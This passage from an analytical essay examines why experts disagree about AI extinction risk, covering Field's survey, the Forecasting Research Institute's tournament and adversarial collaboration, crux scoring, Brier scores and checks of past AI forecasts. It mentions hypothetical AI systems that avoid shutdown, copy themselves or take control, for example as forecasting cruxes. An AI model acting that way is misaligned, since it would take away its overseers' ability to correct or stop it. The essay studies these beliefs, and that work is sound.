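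IBM isn't a frontier laboratory, and the developers were discussing faulty products, not extinction. All of them had dealt with risks before, so they may be more careful than average. Three of the researchers who classified the answers also worked for IBM, although they discussed the categories with colleagues who didn't. Still, the division of labour isn't peculiar to IBM, and it can lead people to accept a larger risk than they intend. Suppose that five teams each check one part of a new model, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. Each team finds a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in its part, considers that acceptable and approves the launch. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent, and every team might have refused to launch at that level.

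Even employees who know the total may not be able to act on it. An engineer who refuses to work on a launch suffers for it, and the company can give the task to somebody else. All the engineers might prefer a delay, and might get one if they refused together, but each has to decide alone. Sun heard staff make the same argument about companies, saying there is no point in stopping unless competitors do too.

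Selective hiring, as in the earlier example of ten job candidates, makes open disagreement less likely, even if nobody asks about risk. If managers favour applicants who are excited about the product, many of the people who would have objected won't be hired.

A laboratory's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what its employees believe. Staff who talk about catastrophe may be sincere even when their company releases a model quickly, because they may have had no say in the decision. Field's participants seem to expect companies in their industry to act in ways that staff may not support. In 12 interviews, they predicted that companies would keep their best research systems to themselves to stay ahead of competitors, and the people who expected this secrecy were also more likely to worry about the lack of outside scrutiny.

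Before a launch, an interviewer could ask each member of the team whether they would go ahead if the decision were theirs alone. If most say no and the launch happens anyway, the way the company makes decisions explains it. If nearly all say yes, the interviewer would need to find out what they thought before they were hired.

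## Experiments that try to change researchers' minds

An experimenter can argue against the reason a researcher gives for a belief and measure whether the belief changes, while an interviewer can only ask her to imagine giving up that reason.

Suppose a sceptic says that AI isn't dangerous because people can always switch it off, and an experimenter shows him evidence that a capable system might prevent this. If he is no more worried afterwards, this may never have been his real reason, or he may not have believed the evidence. To tell which, the experimenter has to measure both how dangerous he thinks AI is and how confident he is that people can switch it off, before and after he sees the evidence.

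### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used roughly this design. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short, randomly chosen passage.

Respondents who agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" also tended to say that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

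These are clusters of statements, and people don't divide so neatly. Forty-three percent of respondents thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about 20 percent agreed with both. The correlations also can't show which belief came first. Someone who trusts the off switch may dismiss the danger for that reason, or may have dismissed the danger first.

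Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

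A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with the term would explain only about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and with 111 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4. Some of the percentages behind Field's argument are also based on very few people. Only 15 percent of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. About 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15 percent is about four people.

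The influence may also run the other way, because people who fear that AI could kill everyone have a reason to read about the risk. The clearest case is the professional safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's survey. There were probably only seven of them, since every average he gives for the group is a multiple of one seventh. They mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and naturally they knew the vocabulary of their own field. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores typically differed from the average by 1.3 points, these few people would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, more than half of what Field found, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

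People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14 percent must have accepted roughly what instrumental convergence predicts while hardly knowing the term.

The low response rate could make the link between familiarity and worry look stronger than it is. Sceptics who have read the safety literature and are tired of the subject might delete the survey email, while sceptics who are new to these ideas might answer out of curiosity. The survey would then miss people who are familiar with the research but unworried by it.

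The readings test Field's inference better than the correlations do, because they were assigned at random. The first, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. The second came from Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and the third from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline. If ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism, people who read Russell should have become more worried than people who read the WIRED article.

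Respondents liked Russell's passage best. On average they became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any passage. This is only weak evidence against his inference, because just 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If people's answers typically shift by 0.8 points on a five-point scale for no particular reason, an experiment of this size would need an effect of about two thirds of a point to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and few essays change anyone's views that much in five minutes.

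Comments from some readers also suggest that they already knew this sort of argument and had rejected it. One objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph. Another compared it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and said that many essays had already explained what was wrong with those. Field himself suggests that the small shifts reflect robust worldviews and perhaps some defensiveness. This fits poorly with his point about unfamiliarity, since people who merely lack information should be easy to inform.

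If a standard text fails to change a researcher's mind, that is poor evidence that they hold their view because they want to believe it, since the text may not have addressed their actual reason. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell substantially and durably after conversations in which a language model answered each person's own version of a conspiracy theory. Psychologists had often assumed that such believers ignore evidence because they want to believe. A stronger experiment would ask each researcher why they are worried or unworried, then address that reason for a random half of them and an unrelated reason for the rest.

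### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far longer to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and had incentives to write explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

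The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's view. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when the result can't embarrass them. Forecasters who are wrong about 2100 won't find out soon, as they would with a forecast about next year.

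In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. But both patterns have innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people will expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary and the end of the century to be terrible. And people commonly think their opinions are more widespread than they are, even when nothing is at stake.

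Some critics thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and needed longer to absorb them. One participant complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another complained that discussion had tailed off. If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have moved closer to agreement.

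### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment they ran in April and May 2023. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the work in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

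The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained themselves well. It also recruited 11 worried participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. The institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

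The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every fortnight each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The sceptics were therefore exposed to much more of the other side's case than the worried participants were.

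| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Average sceptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average worried participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose but their average fell, so the results don't clearly show that they became more worried. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typing error. Among the worried participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them.

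Even this modest convergence owed little to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take notice. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the political response to AI, including one who went from 60 percent to 30. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason. These are people's own explanations, and they may be wrong. A comparison group that made the same forecasts over the same two months without debating would have shown how much the news alone could change forecasts.

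Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had said for itself. Sceptics could explain why an AI system might seek power whatever its goal, and worried participants could explain why killing every last human is hard. Rosenberg and colleagues have therefore at least ruled out the possibility that the two sides disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a good summary doesn't prove deep understanding.

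### How a crux can widen a disagreement

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250. The answer to a good crux can move the two sides' estimates further apart as well as closer together.

In an invented example, a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent and would raise that to 30 percent if a certain event happened by 2030. A sceptic would go from 0.12 percent to 1 percent. If the event happens, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 29. In proportion, the sceptic has moved much further, since his estimate has risen about eightfold and hers by half.

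Because the event would raise both estimates, its absence has to lower them. If she gives the event a 25 percent chance, her present 20 percent must be the average of the two cases:

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × *x* = 20, so *x* ≈ 16.7 percent

If he gives the event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the same calculation puts his estimate at 0.10 percent. The gap would then be about 16.6 points, smaller than it is today.

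Each therefore expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. The sceptic is nearly sure the event won't happen, so he expects her estimate to fall to 16.9 percent on average. She expects his to rise to 0.33 percent, nearly three times its current level. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, because anyone who could foresee changing their estimate in a particular direction should already have changed it.

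The institute measures how useful a question is to one person by its value of information, which is the size of the update they should expect from learning the answer. Write *p* for the person's current estimate, *c* for the chance they give the event, *p*₁ for their estimate if it happens and *p*₀ for their estimate if it doesn't. The institute's worked example fits a standard formula from information theory:

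value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. The institute also gives each question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is what someone would learn by finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In its example, Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28 percent if it did and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. The question's value to her is about 2 percent of the maximum, which would put it among the best questions for the worried group. The invented event above has a value of about 2 percent for the worried person and 3 percent for the sceptic.

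A second measure, the value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree after learning the answer to a question. It is positive if they should expect to disagree less and negative if they should expect to disagree more. In the institute's ideal case, Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44, so they should agree almost completely once they know whether it happened.

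Rosenberg and colleagues found nothing like that among the real participants. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. Several more years of progress without such an ability appearing would somewhat reassure the worried participants.

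The table gives median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't combine the way one person's estimates should.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
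| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Progress in technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Faster economic growth in the United States | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

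Faster growth, government testing of models and the politicisation of AI risk, all popular topics of public debate, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. Learning the answers to these questions would barely change these participants' views on extinction risk, though people may have other good reasons to argue about them.

The two groups also wanted to learn different things, so evidence that satisfied one could leave the other's views unchanged. Worried participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, meaning whether researchers can make AI systems act as people intend. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

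For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would be 1 percent if superforecasters as a group changed their view and 0.02 percent if they didn't. This looks like deference, but it may not come from a wish to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they respect as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. They didn't test which explanation was right. A later study could do so by telling some participants only that their peers had changed their minds, and also telling others what evidence had persuaded those peers.

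Low scores for cruxes don't prove that people are stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. The researchers also didn't ask how several surprises together would affect people's estimates, so the results don't show that the gap would remain even after a very eventful decade.

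### Three rounds of the Delphi study

Between rounds, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* received histograms of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments with summaries of them, but they didn't debate face to face.

After the last round, experts still disagreed sharply about how likely each risk was to end in catastrophe. They disagreed more about subjects with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about some familiar harms such as cybercrime. Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning predicts this, because vague evidence makes it easier for people to believe what they want. But so does the simpler idea that people fall back on their prior beliefs when they have little evidence.

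Other disagreements were about values. Experts who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much responsibility a company that rents out computing power should bear for what its customers build. More evidence wouldn't necessarily resolve that disagreement, and the fact that it persists isn't evidence of hidden motives.

The design also makes it hard to interpret changes in ratings between rounds. Experts saw the ratings and comments at the same time, so those who moved towards the average could have been deferring to the group or learning from the comments. The researchers filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged without reconsidering it. 58 of the 272 didn't finish all three rounds. If ten people rate a risk and the two most worried drop out, the remaining eight will look closer to agreement even though nobody has changed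 their mind.

The written comments don't show which of these happened. One expert wrote that developers are mainly responsible because they decide how a model is designed. That is a sensible defence of the rating, but it may not be why the expert gave it. To find out whether comments change ratings, the researchers could have shown a random half of the panel only the histograms and the other half only the comments.

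### Why so few people moved

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether their participants' beliefs came mainly from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the project, adds personality as a possible explanation. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests that they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. These are only hypotheses, because each group had just 11 people.

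Small updates are also common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many had ended up with a more refined version of their old theory. A lack of movement therefore doesn't prove that AI researchers are arguing in bad faith, since the same thing happens across much of science.

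Differences in prior belief explain the 2023 results best. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people can't go on disagreeing if they start from identical priors, know each other's conclusions and know that everyone involved is rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is hard to defend. The participants in 2023 plainly didn't share priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

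Such a difference takes a lot of evidence to overcome. To move from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Five separate findings, each three times as likely if the danger is real, would be enough. A worried person who started at 20 percent and accepted the same evidence would end up at 98 percent.

The participants' answers about the more distant future also fit this explanation. Both groups thought AI was very likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median worried participant at 88). The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried participants 40 percent, to a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.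 But the worried participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. If the sceptics had simply wanted AI to be harmless, they would be unlikely to have given such outcomes a 30 percent chance.

Familiar arguments should also have little effect, because a person's starting estimate already takes them into account. All 11 sceptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament before the collaboration began, and the worried participants knew the subject well. If this explanation is right, newcomers should change their estimates more than veterans. Half of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 said that a single conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and many of them were probably newer to the subject. Field's results fit less well, because many of his respondents hardly knew the ideas and still barely changed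 their views. But his readings were short and his sample was small.

Motive is the hardest explanation to test with these experiments, because nobody assigned participants to a side at random. The superforecasters had no obvious financial stake in AI being safe, though people known for sober forecasts may be uncomfortable predicting the end of the world. Some of the worried participants worked in a field where jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously. If concern for their jobs had kept their estimates high, they should have resisted good news, but more than half of them lowered their estimates, several because governments were paying more attention. This is mild evidence against a financial motive for worry in this group, though a motive may still have shaped their initial beliefs.

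The participants' answers from 2023 can be used later to check whether a stated crux was real, which would be a better test than the one the collaboration carried out. The milestones that researchers named in Field's interviews allow the same kind of check, but the participants' answers are more exact because each participant recorded how much a particular event would change their estimate. If testers find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a sceptic who said this would raise his estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent should be near 1 percent, unless other news has reassured him.

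## Predictions and self-assessments checked against what happened

Someone who doubted in 2021 that AI would ever do serious mathematics may sincerely remember, five years later, having expected it all along. Pre-registering a prediction prevents this by recording the forecast, its date and the test for settling it before anyone knows the outcome. A collection of such forecasts can also show whether a person tends to err in the direction they stood to gain from.

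How a forecast will be judged matters as much as its date. Fifty-eight percent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, but unless somebody decides beforehand who will judge whether a discovery is Nobel-level, both sides could claim to have been right.

The usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome. Write *p* for the probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

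score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by announcing the probability they believe. Announcing a different one raises the expected score by the square of the gap between the two. An executive who privately thinks a product has a 50 percent chance of shipping on time, but says 80, adds 0.09 to her expected score. The penalty is tiny when both probabilities are small. Someone who believes 1 percent and says 5 adds only 0.0016, too little to notice in a record of ordinary length. Nobody would be alive to score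 a p(doom) estimate if AI caused human extinction.

The score also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, because it squares the errors. To look for a motive, one has to compare a person's average forecast with how often the events happened. Suppose the executive gives her launches an 80 percent chance on average and only half ship on time. Her forecasts are 30 points too high on average, which is the direction that suits her. But if an outside engineer with no bonus at stake also averages 80 percent for the same launches, the bonus probably isn't the cause.

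### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people expect wonderful technologies to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Applied to AI timelines, the claim is specific enough to check against old predictions. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

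Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 95 predictions made since 1950 and could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of them. Only 12 of these (22 percent) placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 11 would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly across a fifty-year range.

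AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check on a later version of the data. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but it doesn't rule out others. The law could still hold for the predictions Maes collected, which were about copying minds, because copying a mind might save someone's life and human-level AI wouldn't obviously do so. A wish for money or standing could also bias predictions, and it needn't vary with age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

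Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Predicting such a date makes a researcher's work seem important, and nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. The predictions fit the joke better than they fit the law. Of the 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no different from anybody else.

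That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a date, not whether the person was an expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, but it affects only the comparison between the groups. With the groups combined, 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 percent, still fall 16 to 25 years ahead.

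Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictors' actual fields. The table combines his results with the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Here, "AGI researchers" means people who work specifically on building general AI.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 2051 |
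| Futurists | 47% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 2101 |

AGI researchers, who had the most to gain from general AI being close, were among those who expected it soonest. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations. The researchers may be too optimistic about their own project, as people usually are. They may be close enough to the work to see what others can't yet see. Or people who are already optimistic about general AI may be the ones who choose to work on it, and Grace finds it hard to imagine that this explains none of the difference. She tried to tell the explanations apart by the spread of predicted dates, but all three would produce much the same curves.

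The arrival date won't fully settle the matter either. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the AGI researchers will have been right, but so will people who were merely optimistic.

### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known thinkers on AI risk, looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for top secondary school students, and asked whether an AI would be good enough for a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025.

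Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He had first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% so that he could score it.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, could not use tools or the internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language.

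Even this carefully worded forecast led to an argument about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano explained on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before that summer's contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
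|---|---|---|
| Probability of a gold medal | 8% | 16% |
| Brier score, given that it happened | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Brier score if it had not happened | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky did better, but both did badly, since someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

The result is also weak evidence about whose view of AI is sounder. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now put the odds that Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one at two to one, or 67 percent. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been 92 to 84 in favour of Christiano's forecast, or only 52 percent.

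Even 67 percent is too high a probability that Yudkowsky understands AI better than Christiano does. Christiano called the forecast a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and neither man had spent long on it. One reader proposed multiplying the odds for Yudkowsky by 1.05 instead of 2, which would move the observer from 50 percent to about 51. Luck also mattered, because the forecast allowed four attempts and, as readers with olympiad experience pointed out, some years' problems happen to suit machines.

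Suppose the two men always disagreed on such questions, with Yudkowsky at 16 percent and the other at 8, and Yudkowsky's figure was always correct. It would still take about 67 independent questions, on average, before the evidence favoured him by ten to one. Each time the event happened, the evidence would shift strongly towards him, but that would be only about one time in six, and it would shift slightly away from him each time the event didn't happen.

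### The 2022 tournament three years on

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament still disagreed after months of argument. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

They underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what in fact happened.

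| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2022, the AI experts in this tournament predicted less progress than happened. If they were exaggerating progress because their careers benefit from excitement, they should have predicted more than happened. This counts against the simplest version of the charge that experts' predictions are marketing, at least for these experts, most of whom didn't work at frontier laboratories.

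Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about their own fields.

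Another set of contests, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, produced a similar pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests such as MATH, the superforecasters by more. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. The researchers wouldn't have improved if they had been defending a conclusion regardless of the evidence.

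Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a later set of forecasts that, taken together, slightly overestimated it. Because the direction of the error changed within a few years, it is hard to attribute the errors to a constant motive.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Many people had hoped the tournament would show whose p(doom) to trust, but these results give no reason to favour the estimates of either the most worried or the least worried forecasters.

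This doesn't prove that skill at short-term forecasting is useless for judging long-term risk, because the settled questions were a poor test of skill. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Superforecasters and experts also had nearly identical accuracy overall. A test that barely separates good forecasters from bad ones can't show what the good ones believe. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

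### Forecasters who can be asked again

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly, so we can see who changes their mind after getting something wrong. In 2026 it asked about AGI under a demanding definition. The AI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

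According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

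The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is earlier than the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Someone who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI this century at 80 percent and the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. They would reach an even chance only in the late 2050s.

Nobody can score these dates for a long time, and the panel itself will then judge them. A panellist who has forecast 2060 has some reason to deny in 2045 that AGI has arrived. The panel's nearer forecasts are better tests. Its experts expect AI to reach 80 percent success by 2030 on tasks in METR's benchmark that take a person eight hours, and someone outside the panel will measure the result.

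*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, can be checked sooner. It describes AI taking over AI research and far surpassing human ability within three years. A scenario isn't quite a forecast, because its writers have to choose one story out of many possible ones. But Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It is therefore fair to judge Kokotajlo by the dates, but less fair to judge his co-authors by them.

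In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That date may be too late, because in the scenario AI later speeds up its own development.

This time the forecasts erred towards the kind of drama that made the forecasters famous, but that doesn't prove a motive. A single scenario is roughly one test of a general outlook, however many numbers it contains, because a wrong assumption about the speed of progress makes most of them wrong together. The mistakes also didn't all go the same way, since AI companies' revenue ran ahead of the scenario. And people who mainly wanted to protect their reputations would hardly have published numbers that anyone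 could check, then announced that they had missed them. The exercise is weaker, though, because the forecasters also chose how to score their own predictions.

The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up research in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it explains that METR's experiment on the subject hadn't come out yet. The project now estimates about the same speedup for late 2025 as it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

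### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

For that experiment, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects in early 2025. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

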